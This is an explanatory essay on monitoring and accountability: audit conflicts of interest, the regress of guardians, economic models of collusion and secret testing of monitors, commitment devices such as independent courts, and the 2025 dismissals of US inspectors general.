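Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of £2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. The firm finds that the client has overstated its earnings, and knows that the client will leave if the firm reports this. Reporting it would cost the firm £20 million. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the truth will come out and cost it £100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business, or £5 million on average. The firm is financially better off keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above one in five. Inspections by the oversight board help by raising that chance.

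The example is too simple because individual partners also influence a firm's decisions. One client may be a small part of a large firm's business but most of the work of the partner who runs the audit. That partner might keep quiet even when the firm as a whole would lose from it. The experiments on self-serving judgement also suggest that auditors may persuade themselves that the client's figures are acceptable, without weighing what they stand to gain or lose.

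Credit-rating agencies, which companies also pay to judge them, provide some evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

### Replacing the company as paymaster

Forcing companies to change audit firms regularly would make each client worth less to its auditor. In the example, a firm that had to hand over in two years would value the client at only £4 million, less than the £5 million it could expect to lose by keeping quiet. The next firm would also see the old one's work. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the stock-market regulator, testified in favour of this rule in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. The oversight board considered it again in 2011 and later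 dropped it. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies to change firms after ten years, although member states may allow up to twenty if the company invites other firms to compete for the work.

Under rotation, a new auditor has to learn the business and may miss things the old one would have spotted. The company also still chooses the next firm, so auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's auditors had to leave a client after three years, yet they falsified nearly a third of their reports.

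A draw would remove that problem, but it is harder to organise for large companies than for towns. Italy has more than 150,000 accountants who can audit a town. Four firms audit most of the world's largest companies, and any given company will already be using some of the four as consultants. That might leave one or two candidates for the draw. Somebody would also have to set the fee. Auditors with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, unless somebody repeated part of it, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

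Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, would have insurers hire the auditors. A company would insure its investors against losses from false accounts and publish the amount of coverage and the premium. Companies with more coverage at a lower price would look safer to investors (NYU Stern, *Professor Joshua Ronen is quoted in a story*, 2018). The insurer would need an auditor to judge the risk, and would want an honest report because it would have to pay for any losses. But insurers also compete for customers, and after a company collapsed they would have a strong reason to argue that their policy didn't cover the losses.

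Other proposals include breaking up the large audit firms and giving public investors more power over the choice of auditor. Legal scholars writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) argue that the earlier proposals either do little to reduce the conflict of interest or cost the profession so much that audit quality might suffer. They may be too pessimistic about combining rotation with a random draw, which nobody has tried on large companies. But the Gujarat and Italian results come from small factories and town budgets, so they don't show how it would work for a multinational bank.

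American companies still choose and pay their auditors in 2026. Britain's government promised a stronger audit regulator after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, but has still not created one. In the United States, the debate has moved from how to strengthen the audit oversight board to whether to keep it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC already appoints the board's members and can dismiss them, and the president can now dismiss the commissioners who run the SEC.

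## Who guards the guardians

Above the auditors of a large American company now stand the oversight board, the SEC and the president. People added each layer because they doubted the one below, and the same doubt applies to the top one. Juvenal's question about the guards amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Every guardian is self-interested.
2. A self-interested guardian misbehaves unless somebody watches.
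3. Whoever watches a guardian is also a guardian.
4. The number of guardians is finite.

The *regress of guardians* is the argument that every guardian needs another to watch them, but the supply of guardians must run out. The guardian at the top, whom nobody watches, then has no reason to do the job, so the one below has no real watcher either, and so on down to the lowest guardian.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because three people could watch one another in a circle, so that everyone has a watcher. The argument also needs the premise that nobody helps to guard their own guardian. Replies to the argument reject one of its premises.

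### Guardians who need no guard

Hurwicz denies that self-interest would corrupt every guardian. He uses the word *intervenor* for a guardian whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who can also stop misconduct lower down, through power, money, charisma or public respect. An honest clerk whom everybody ignores wouldn't count. One intervenor is enough to end a chain of guardians, because she does her job without being watched and watches the guardians below her. Hurwicz thinks that intervenors may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

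If such officials are rare, it matters how many people have the power to intervene. Suppose one official in ten is honest in this way. A single chief inspector then has a 10% chance of being honest, but if any of 20 officials could expose a bribery ring, the chance that at least one is honest is 88%. This assumes honest people are spread evenly across governments, whereas the dice experiments in Bangalore and Copenhagen suggest that they are drawn to some governments and avoid others.

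Some enforcement needs no guardian. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and tribes in what is now Washington state that left offenders on an island without a boat.

Hurwicz also considers voters as the last guardian. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to control the police. Voters are self-interested too, but they suffer when the police are corrupt, so they want honest police without being paid to. They still have to find out what is going on, and one voter has about as little reason to investigate as a Javanese villager had to measure the gravel in the road. Hurwicz also assumes that the election is free.

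### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz also describes a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says the circle works if being watched makes people honest, but whether it does is most of what the argument was about.

Suppose three guards protect a treasure worth £9,000. Any guard who sees a theft, or sees another guard ignore one, can have the culprit expelled from the guards' guild, which costs the culprit £10,000. Guard 1 won't steal alone, since guard 2 would report him for fear of being reported by guard 3. But if guard 1 takes the treasure and gives the others £3,000 each, nobody reports anybody and all three are better off. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, but the guards can still abandon it together.

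The owner of the treasure could offer £5,000 to any guard who reports a theft. Guard 1 would then have to pay the other two more than £10,000 between them for their silence, which the treasure wouldn't cover. With ten guards in the circle, a reward of just over £1,000 would be enough. This advantage of a large circle depends on an owner who is outside the circle and pays the reward, but if the treasure is public money, the person who pays is another guardian.

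In *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, Levine and Modica (2016) worked out when such a ring can last if checking takes effort and is sometimes mistaken. Each member is first meant to do an agreed task, such as paying into a common fund. Each then checks whether a neighbour did it, and punishes the neighbour if it seems they didn't. In the next round, each checks whether the neighbour carried out the last check, and so on. The group leaves it to chance whether another round takes place, so that nobody knows in advance which will be the last. If they knew, nobody would bother to check in that round, so nobody would fear skipping the round before it, and so on back to the original task.

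Suppose a check takes £200 worth of a member's effort, a punishment costs £1,000, and skipping a check raises the chance of punishment in the next round from 10% to 60%. Skipping then costs £500 on average if another round is certain, and £200 if the chance of another round is 40%, which is just enough to keep members checking. The group won't want a higher chance of another round, since every round uses up effort and punishes one honest member in ten by mistake. If skipping raised the chance of punishment by less than 20 percentage points, checking wouldn't be worth the effort even if another round were certain, and the ring would collapse.

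The ring enforces whatever its members agree on. Levine and Modica wrote about collusive groups, including lobbies and criminal gangs. A ring of police officers could use the same method to punish anyone who reports a colleague.

### Supervisors who side with the people below them

*Collusion*, here meaning secret cooperation at the principal's expense, is also a problem in an ordinary chain of command. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and the owner sees only how many parts arrive. If the engineer earns a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, and the owner can dock the worker's pay by, say, £50 for each fault the engineer reports.

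This stops working once the engineer and the worker can secretly trade favours. If the engineer finds four faults and reports none, he saves the worker £200, which they can share. In Tirole's simplest case, the owner is then better off not hiring an engineer. The engineer is still worth hiring if the owner can observe something else related to quality, such as customers' complaints, and base his pay on it.

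The favours are seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers and told managers little. In return, the workers gave them a calmer workplace and blamed problems on people higher up.

Tirole also explains why supervisors tend to collude with the people below them. The worker knows how hard he worked, so he can tell whether the foreman covered for him, while the owner can't easily tell whether the foreman has been loyal. People at the bottom also tend to stay longer than managers do. Where the people at the bottom stay only briefly, as suspects do in a police station, the levels above can collude against them.

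Organisations can respond by keeping relationships short. France has corps of senior civil servants who move between organisations, and companies hire consultants who stay only briefly. Organisations can also run by fixed rules. A foreman may know that a worker had a good reason to be absent and still have no power to excuse the absence. Both responses waste some of what supervisors know.

The danger also depends on what kind of evidence the supervisor collects. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) showed that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra when the report is "hard" information, roughly meaning evidence that others can verify. But a supervisor can also take a favour in return for not looking, which leaves no evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) finds that the principal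 can ignore this kind of collusion if inspections are cheap and likely to produce evidence.

### Planting a violation

A supervisor nobody has bribed may still be too lazy to check. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob will know the answer. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

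Rahman proposes that Ann occasionally take money from the till herself, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

A town could use the same idea to check its food inspector. Suppose it hires Dora to find out whether he visited the kitchens he reports on. Checking a report costs her £10 of effort. For one report in ten, the town secretly tells the inspector to invent the visit. Dora earns £120 if she catches an invented visit and loses £20 if she raises a false alarm.

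| What Dora does | If it is a test (10%) | If it isn't (90%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | £110 | −£10 | £2 |
| Reports "clean" without checking | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Raises the alarm without checking | £120 | −£20 | −£6 |

Checking is her best choice. The reward times the chance of a test must exceed the cost of checking, or she would call everything clean. The fine times the chance of no test must also exceed that cost, or she would call everything false. If the town tested only one report in a hundred, the reward would have to exceed £1,000. Rahman's general result requires very large payments for the same reason, which a real employer may be unable to afford.

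The town must also allow for violations it didn't order. If Dora reports an invented visit that wasn't a test, this scheme fines her £20. She can't tell these visits from tests, so she will report both as long as more than one in seven of the invented visits she finds are tests. If the inspector invents so many visits without orders that tests fall below that share, she does better to keep quiet, unless the town investigates her reports before fining her.

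Rahman also shows why Ann doesn't need anyone to watch for every trick Bob might try. Suppose he weighs the cash instead of counting it. If weighing misses some shortfalls, he will fail some tests and lose pay. If it reveals every shortfall that counting would, Ann has no reason to mind. The same is true of any deviation that no test could detect, because Bob still monitors just as well. He might then deviate from the new method too, but if he has a limited number of options, this regress must end. Ann doesn't need a second monitor to repeat Bob's count because she already knows the answer, whereas the regulator in Gujarat needed engineers to repeat the auditors' readings.

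She has to keep her promise. On a night when Bob reports a mismatch, she could deny having taken anything and save his wage. To prevent this, she might put a note in a sealed envelope beforehand. Rahman also describes a version with two workers and a monitor, in which all payments are made among the three and add up to zero. The person who gives the secret orders then can't gain money by lying about them, because there is no surplus like the one that tempted the footbridge collector. Such promises are harder to secure at the top of a state. Myerson (2009) argues that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing power, and that the leader must be credibly committed to paying those rewards.

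Many organisations already run secret tests. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol to see whether the officers hand them in. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport security, superimposes pictures of bombs on X-ray screens. Staging real violations can be expensive, since a worker told to shirk produces nothing. Rahman suggests a harmless signal instead, such as telling the worker to change the colour of his socks.

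### When the monitor hears about the test

Suppose the food inspector warns Dora whenever the town has told him to invent a visit. She can stop checking, raise the alarm only when he warns her, and earn £12 per report on average instead of £2. She would pay him up to £100 for each warning. If he then starts inventing visits for his own benefit, nobody will notice.

A partial leak can be nearly as bad. If the inspector warns her about half the tests, the chance of a test on a day without a warning falls to about 5%. Checking then loses her £3.70 on average, so she stops checking. With these payments, the scheme breaks down once she hears about more than roughly 18% of the tests. Rahman admits that no contract can stop the monitor from buying the secret when there is only one worker, although a second worker makes a collusion-resistant contract possible.

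Checkpoint managers at San Francisco's airport received warnings when undercover inspectors came to test whether screeners could spot fake bombs and weapons, according to the Associated Press article *Airport screeners alerted to inspectors*. Gene Bencomo, who had worked for the private company that ran the checkpoints, made the allegation in 2005, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) confirmed it the next year.

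The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) also investigated an email from a senior TSA official headed "Notice of Possible Security Test". In 2008 a House committee backed a bill, *H. R. 5909* (2008), to prohibit telling screeners about covert tests in advance.

A secret test also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The CBS News report *A security warning, buried* said that undercover tests had found serious weaknesses at checkpoints across the country and that the TSA had not responded five months later.

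### Watching a few people instead of everyone

Institutions can also keep monitors honest without tests. Villages in rural Japan once had to stop people from taking too much wood from shared forests, where everybody was tempted and offenders were hard to spot. They hired a few "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. The detectives could have taken bribes, but a few people with a public job were much easier to watch than a whole village in a forest, and they had reputations to lose.

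*The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) models this idea as one dilemma inside another. In the hard dilemma, one person trusts another, who can either make a sacrifice to honor that trust or cheat. In the easy dilemma, people can make a smaller sacrifice to support an institution that fines cheats and makes cheating easier to see. All they gain is a better reputation, which makes others more likely to trust them later.

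Suppose being trusted is worth £200, and each person has a chance to be trusted in half of all rounds. Repaying trust costs £30, and others find out about cheating one time in four. Cheating therefore costs ¼ × ½ × £200 = £25 in lost trust next round, and nobody will pay £30 now to save £25 later. Supporting the institution costs £10, and others notice three times in four whether someone has paid it. Suppose also that with enough support the institution can fine cheats £10 and raise their chance of exposure to one half. The figures below are for the simplest case, where people trust only those with a good record.

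| | Cost now | Trust at stake next round | How much £1 next round must be worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying trust, no institution | £30 | £25 | £1.20 |
| Supporting the institution | £10 | £71.25 | £0.14 |
| Repaying trust, with the institution | £20 | £47.50 | £0.42 |

The £30 cost falls to £20 because a cheat now pays a £10 fine. The fine also reduces what a cheat can expect from being trusted to £190, the figure used in the last two rows. Without the institution, people would cooperate only if they valued a pound in the next round at £1.20 or more, and nobody does. With it, anyone who values that pound at 42p or more repays trust. Reputation was too weak to solve the hard problem directly, but it was strong enough to get people to support an institution that solves it.

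The arrangement works only if supporting the institution is cheaper and easier to observe than repaying trust. Most importantly, enough supporters must repay trust to make trusting them worthwhile. If trusting somebody costs k and brings back b when they repay it, the share of supporters who repay must be at least k/b. In the example, if people's valuations of next round's pound are spread evenly between nothing and £1, then 86% of people support the institution and 58% repay trust, so about two-thirds of supporters are trustworthy. That is well above the 30% needed if trusting costs £30 and brings back £100. If trusting costs £70, the share needed rises to 70%, and a record of support is no longer a good enough reason to trust someone. People then have nothing to gain from supporting the institution, and it collapses.

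The institution also has to be efficient. Lie-Panis and colleagues compared one that turned each unit of support into three units of incentives with one that produced only a third of a unit. The less efficient one barely increased cooperation. The institution fails too when most people care little about the future, because too few support it. When people are patient and cooperation is already easy, it works but wastes money.

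The model also leaves out corruption. People in it can refuse to support the institution, but they can't corrupt it for their own gain, as a detective could by taking money from wood thieves. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) includes bribes. In its model, taxes pay the members of an institution that tells everyone who has a good reputation. If an audit catches a member taking a bribe, that member loses the job and that round's salary. The smallest bribe worth taking is therefore the chance of an audit multiplied by the salary. With a 5% chance and a £2,000 salary, it is £100.

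Suppose 1,000 people each pay £100 in tax, and all of it goes on the salaries of the institution's members. Someone who dodges the tax by bribing every member must pay them a total of £100,000 multiplied by the audit rate. If each member is audited once in 1,000 rounds, the bribes cost £100, the same as the tax. Audits must be somewhat more frequent than that, because honest people sometimes get a bad reputation by mistake while bribers never do. Cutting the institution's funding makes its members cheaper to bribe. Kessinger and Plotkin don't say who carries out the audits, and somebody must still watch the auditors, but auditing a few members occasionally is a much smaller job than watching 1,000 people.

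### Protecting informants

The leak in San Francisco became known because a former employee reported it. Colleagues, clerks and neighbours often know about misconduct that no auditor could find, but the person they would report may be able to retaliate.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows why it doesn't work for a ministry to investigate an official whenever his clerk complains and never otherwise. An investigation then proves that the clerk complained, so the official can threaten to ruin her if one ever happens. She stays silent and he never has to carry out the threat, whereas he would have to pay a bribe every time it worked.

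The remedy is to investigate now and then without a complaint. The clerk can then plausibly deny complaining, and the official will sometimes have to carry out his threat or lose credibility. In one of their examples, which I have put into pounds, corruption is worth £5,000 to the official, and an investigation costs him £10,000 if he is corrupt. Each £1 of harm he does to the clerk costs him £20. If he is corrupt, the clerk gains £4,000 from an investigation that follows her complaint and £1,000 from one that happens without a complaint.

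The best policy is to investigate half of the officials whom clerks accuse and about 5% of those whom they clear. An investigation costs a corrupt official £10,000, so if he lets the clerk complain, he loses £5,000 on average, which cancels his gain. To silence her, he has to threaten harm worth about £4,350. If he is investigated anyway, he loses £10,000 from the investigation and £87,000 from carrying out the threat. A 5% chance of losing that £97,000 also averages about £5,000, so he has no reason to be corrupt either way.

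The ratio between the two rates determines whether clerks speak up, and their level determines whether corruption is worthwhile. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest first giving informants enough cover that they start to complain, then increasing both rates in proportion. If complaints then fall, corruption has probably fallen too. A low number of complaints alone could reflect either honesty or fear. Among eBay users, who could retaliate against one another, 99.1% of feedback was positive.

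Rahman uses chance for a different purpose. Ann's random tests give Bob a reason to find something out, while the clerk already knows, and random investigations protect her by hiding whether she complained. They also protect a malicious clerk who wants to harm an honest official, and they take up honest officials' time and worry them. If investigators leak the names of complainants, clerks lose this protection.

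The ministry must also keep investigating people whom nobody has accused, although it would save money by stopping. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building these investigations into the way it collects reports. For example, a computer could turn about one in ten "clean" answers into complaints before anyone at the ministry saw them. Officials would then investigate half of all complaints without knowing which were real.

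## Who creates the checks and who can remove them

Random investigations can protect a clerk who informs on an official, but a minister has to order them, and the minister may have friends with something to hide. Brazil's audit lottery and Italy's draw for town auditors also exist only because people in power created them. Anyone who blames bad government on selfish officials therefore has to explain why such officials would adopt checks on themselves.

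Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), argue that legal scholars often commit the *inside/outside fallacy*, in which they explain officials' behaviour from outside the system, as a political scientist would, and then give advice from inside it, as if to a judge who only wants to do right. In their invented example, a scholar writes that all officials are ambitious and want more power, and then recommends that judges solve the problem by adopting certain rules of constitutional law. But judges are officials too, so if the diagnosis is right, they will follow the advice only when it adds to their own power.

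### Dinosaurs and overcoats

Economists already knew the problem as the *determinacy paradox*. Welfare economists used to advise governments as if they would carry out any policy that benefited the public. Public choice economists then built models in which politicians pursue their own interests. In such a model, a tariff might survive because the protected industry pays for election campaigns. The model also determines how the government will respond to an economist who recommends abolishing the tariff. Brendan O'Flaherty and Jagdish Bhagwati compared such advice to "telling the dinosaurs to wear overcoats", a comparison Barzun quotes in *Getting Substantive*, a reply to Posner and Vermeule.

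The argument against the reformer has three premises:

1. Officials do what serves their own interests, which is why the present rules work badly.
2. A reform succeeds only if officials adopt it and apply it.
3. The reform would not serve those officials' interests.

If all three are true, recommending the reform is pointless. Posner and Vermeule don't claim that they are, but they object that a scholar can't consistently assume selfishness when diagnosing a problem and public spirit when proposing a solution without explaining the change.

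Barzun replies that the people who cause a problem may not be the people who apply the cure. If footballers dive to win free kicks, a league can increase the penalty for diving. This assumes that players cheat and that referees will apply the penalty honestly, but those assumptions are consistent. American federal judges likewise have different incentives from legislators, because they have life tenure and protected salaries. Posner and Vermeule had foreseen this answer. They say that life tenure frees judges to follow their own preferences, and that when judges disagree, the best single predictor of their votes is usually the party of the president who appointed them. Barzun points out that this is a claim about how judges behave, which other scholars dispute, although Posner and Vermeule had said that their argument didn't rest on any such claim.

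A reformer can, without contradiction, expect more of the people who enforce rules than of the people bound by them, but should be able to explain why the enforcers would behave better. Job security alone is a weak explanation, because it also protects judges with the wrong aims. Evidence can sometimes settle the matter. In Brazil's audit courts, career officials were stricter than politicians' appointees, so a reformer who distrusts politicians has grounds for wanting career officials to judge mayors' accounts.

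Barzun also applies the argument to Posner and Vermeule themselves. Scholars have salaries and reputations too, so by the same reasoning they would take advice about method only when it helped their careers. Posner and Vermeule presumably hoped that some readers would accept their argument because it convinced them, and a reformer can hope the same of some officials.

Officials might also be selfish most of the time and public-spirited occasionally, as in Posner and Vermeule's example of 95% and 5%. They object that it isn't obvious what such an official should do when public-spirited. If Madison was right that ambition must counteract ambition, a judge who cares about the public should still fight for the court's own power.

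Even rare public spirit can matter a great deal if reforms last. Suppose a legislature has a 5% chance each year of acting in the public interest. If it can undo a reform as easily as it passed it, the reform will probably last about a year. If reforms are very hard to undo, one good year is enough to produce a lasting one, and the chance of at least one good year in twenty is 64%. But in the other years, the same legislature can make bad rules equally hard to undo.

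Posner and Vermeule think the most coherent approach is to tell officials how a reform would benefit them. In the US Senate, for example, a minority can block most bills with a filibuster. The minority party wants to keep the filibuster, and the majority party expects to need it later. A reformer could argue that both parties have misjudged, because gridlock harms them both and might help a third party. If true, this argument could persuade selfish politicians. The approach helps only where officials would benefit from a reform and haven't noticed. But rulers have sometimes knowingly accepted limits on their power because they benefited from them.

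### Insurance against losing office

A party that may lose the next election has a reason to want courts that will protect it from the winner. Suppose that in each term an independent court leaves the governing party 10 points worse off, by blocking things it wants to do, and the opposition 15 points better off, by blocking things the government would do to it. A governing party that creates the court loses 10 points this term. If its chance of winning the next election is p, its expected gain next term is 15(1 − p) − 10p, or 15 − 25p. Over the two terms, it gains only if p is below 0.2.

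Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, and for most of that time the Supreme Court rarely opposed the president. In December 1994, days after taking office, President Ernesto Zedillo proposed a constitutional reform that replaced all the justices, required a two-thirds vote in the Senate for new ones, and let a third of the members of either chamber challenge a new law in court. Jodi Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2005) that the party's leaders accepted a stronger court because they were no longer sure of staying in power. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

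The timing fits, but Zedillo had other reasons to want a respected court, including public anger about crime and the political murders of 1994. Comparisons across many places help separate the motives. F. Andrew Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, found that American states gave judges more independence where the parties were closely matched and wanted very different policies. Mark Ramseyer (1994) used the same reasoning to explain why Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, controlled judges' careers more tightly than American politicians did. These findings are correlations, but they all match what the insurance explanation predicts.

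Independent courts can protect a party after it loses power, but not if the next government can replace the judges. In 2024 Mexico's new dominant party, Morena, won the presidency with about 60% of the vote. Morena and its allies had the two-thirds majority in the lower house that they needed to amend the constitution, and an opposition senator gave them the one vote they lacked in the Senate. They then amended the constitution to replace the country's judges with elected ones, starting with the entire Supreme Court in 2025. Morena had little reason to fear the next election, so it had little need for the protection that independent courts had offered the PRI.

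### Cheaper loans

A king who can refuse to repay his debts has to borrow at higher interest. If lenders can earn 5% elsewhere and think there is a one-in-ten chance that the king will repay nothing, they will ask for about 17%. If he can convince them that the chance is one in a hundred, they will ask for about 6%. He would gain by limiting his own power to default, provided that lenders believed the limit would hold. Miller and Hammond's owner of the surplus had the same problem.

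In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Charles II had stopped payments to his bankers in 1672. After 1688 the crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, where many wealthy people had seats, and Parliament backed the government's loans with specific taxes. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term government loans fell from 14% in 1693 to about 3% by the 1730s.

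Critics accept most of these figures but dispute the cause. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in the returns on land and other private assets that the 1688 revolution had made property safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and moved with wars. If the constitution had convinced lenders, rates should have fallen sooner. David Stasavage (2007) found that borrowing was cheaper when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to lenders, controlled Parliament. On his account, Parliament's powers reassured lenders only when those using them wanted the debts repaid.

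It is also unclear how far William III bound himself. He needed money to fight France, and Parliament kept his regular income low so that he would have to keep asking for more. His case shows that a ruler will accept limits from people whose money he needs, but citizens have less of this leverage when their ruler has oil revenue.

### Rules that start later

Rulers accept a limit more easily if it binds somebody else. In 1692 William III vetoed a bill that would have given judges secure posts. In 1701 he accepted an act that did so, but it applied only after the crown passed to the House of Hanover in 1714, when he was dead. However, the 1692 bill would also have paid the judges' salaries out of his own revenue, which may have mattered more to him than their independence.

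In the court example, suppose the party in office passes a law that creates the court only after the next election. The party no longer loses 10 points this term, so it gains whenever 15 − 25p is above zero. This is true when p, its chance of winning, is below 0.6, compared with 0.2 without the delay. If the delay is long enough, nobody knows which party will be in office, so each has more reason to ask whether the rule is a good one.

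New York's politicians agreed to a check on their power to draw electoral districts that would start years later. In 2012 Republicans controlled the state Senate and Democrats the Assembly, and each chamber drew districts that protected its own members. Governor Andrew Cuomo had threatened to veto such maps, but he signed them in exchange for a constitutional amendment that gave the job of drawing districts to a commission after the 2020 census. Voters approved the amendment in 2014. The politicians kept their safe seats for a decade, and neither party could be sure who would control the legislature when the new districts took effect in 2022.

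By then the Democrats controlled both chambers. The commission, split evenly between the parties, couldn't agree, so the Democrats drew their own maps. The state's highest court threw out the maps for Congress and the state Senate, and a court-appointed expert drew new ones. The Democrats would hardly have agreed to the rule in 2012 if they had known how much it would hurt them. But that is only one case, and some Democrats may have expected the commission to fail and leave them free to draw the maps.

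In *Incomplete Designs*, Reich (2016) explains why reforms like this often disappoint. A new rule usually leaves further decisions to somebody, such as how to fill in details or apply it to individual cases, and reformers tend to assume that those decisions will be good. One of his examples is a treaty that protects foreigners whom the police arrest. The treaty exists partly because local governments lacked interest in foreigners, yet those same governments have to carry it out, and they have repeatedly failed to do so. In New York, the leaders of the legislature chose eight of the ten commissioners.

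Delaying when a rule takes effect also does little if officials can guess how it will affect them. A party that has won every election for thirty years will expect to still be in power after a delay of one term.

### What makes a check hard to remove

Writing a check into the constitution helps protect that check, because amending a constitution usually takes more votes than passing a law. Mexico's court had this protection but still lost its judges, because one coalition had nearly all the votes it needed to amend the constitution.

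Divided control helps for a similar reason. Suppose repealing a check takes the agreement of a president and two chambers, and each dislikes the check half the time. If their opinions changed independently, all three would want to repeal it only one-eighth of the time. In practice, one party often wins all three, so the chance is higher.

An oversight body with its own source of money doesn't have to request funds from the people it oversees. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit, so Congress can't cut off its funding by leaving it out of the yearly budget. But in 2025 Congress cut that limit by almost half.

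Public support can protect a check even from a government with the votes to remove it. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had just won 46 of the 48 states, asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that kept striking down his economic laws. His party had large majorities in both houses, but many voters disliked the plan and the Senate shelved it. By then the court had also begun to uphold his laws, which made the plan seem less urgent. In New York, Democrats asked voters in 2021 to loosen the rules on redrawing districts, and the voters refused.

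All these protections work equally well for harmful checks. Roosevelt's supporters thought he was attacking one, since the justices had blocked laws that millions of people had voted for. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy in the parliament of Poland-Lithuania could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. This veto had constitutional status, and many nobles valued it as a protection against the king. Foreign governments paid deputies to use it, and Russia and Prussia, which wanted a weak neighbour, agreed to defend it. Reformers abolished it only in 1791, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among them.

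The people who design a check can't be sure it will work well, so it may be unwise to make it almost impossible to remove. One compromise is to let a government remove it, but only slowly and with publicly stated reasons, so that opponents have time to object. The US Congress chose this approach for inspectors general.

### The inspectors general

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. It put inspectors general inside major departments to look for waste, fraud and misconduct. The president, whose administration they investigate, appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them.

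In 2020 President Donald Trump dismissed two inspectors general, saying only that he had lost confidence in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress responded in 2022 by strengthening the law on such dismissals. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice of a dismissal and "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime).

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments, without giving Congress notice. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that they received identical two-sentence emails giving "changing priorities" as the reason. Department heads then cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

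Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the president could remove them at any time, because the law puts the requirement to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power of removal (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*). In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes rejected that reading and found it obvious that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate them, because Trump could then have given notice and lawfully dismissed them a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".

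The ruling exposes a weakness in procedural protections. The law only delayed a dismissal by a month, so the court found only a month's worth of harm from breaking it. The inspectors have also asked for back pay, but the government would pay it, not Trump. In Hurwicz's terms, the notice period was a rule of the legal game, but in the true game a president could skip it with almost no personal consequences.

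Congress could have added a penalty, for instance by forbidding the government to pay a replacement until the reasons arrived. But to pass that law, reformers would need either the signature of the president they wanted to restrain or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, which let presidents dismiss the heads of many independent agencies without cause. That ruling makes it harder to argue for any limit on a president's power to dismiss inspectors general. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for a final judgment without a trial.

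The inspectors general had few of the protections that make a check hard to remove. Their posts depend on an ordinary law, and in January 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin wrote to Trump objecting that he had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but by June Senate committees were advancing his nominees for the vacant posts. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) counts nearly 20 dismissals in all and reports that the administration also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates and oversees inspectors general.

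Oversight has declined since then, according to Katz and Alms (2026) in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, which describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. Any decline could be partly due to the upheaval itself, since several offices have had a series of temporary heads. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department's inspector general post had been filled temporarily for longer than the law allows (*Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*). It reached a similar finding about Mark Priebe, who had been acting inspector general at the Education Department. The GAO reports such violations but can't remove anyone.

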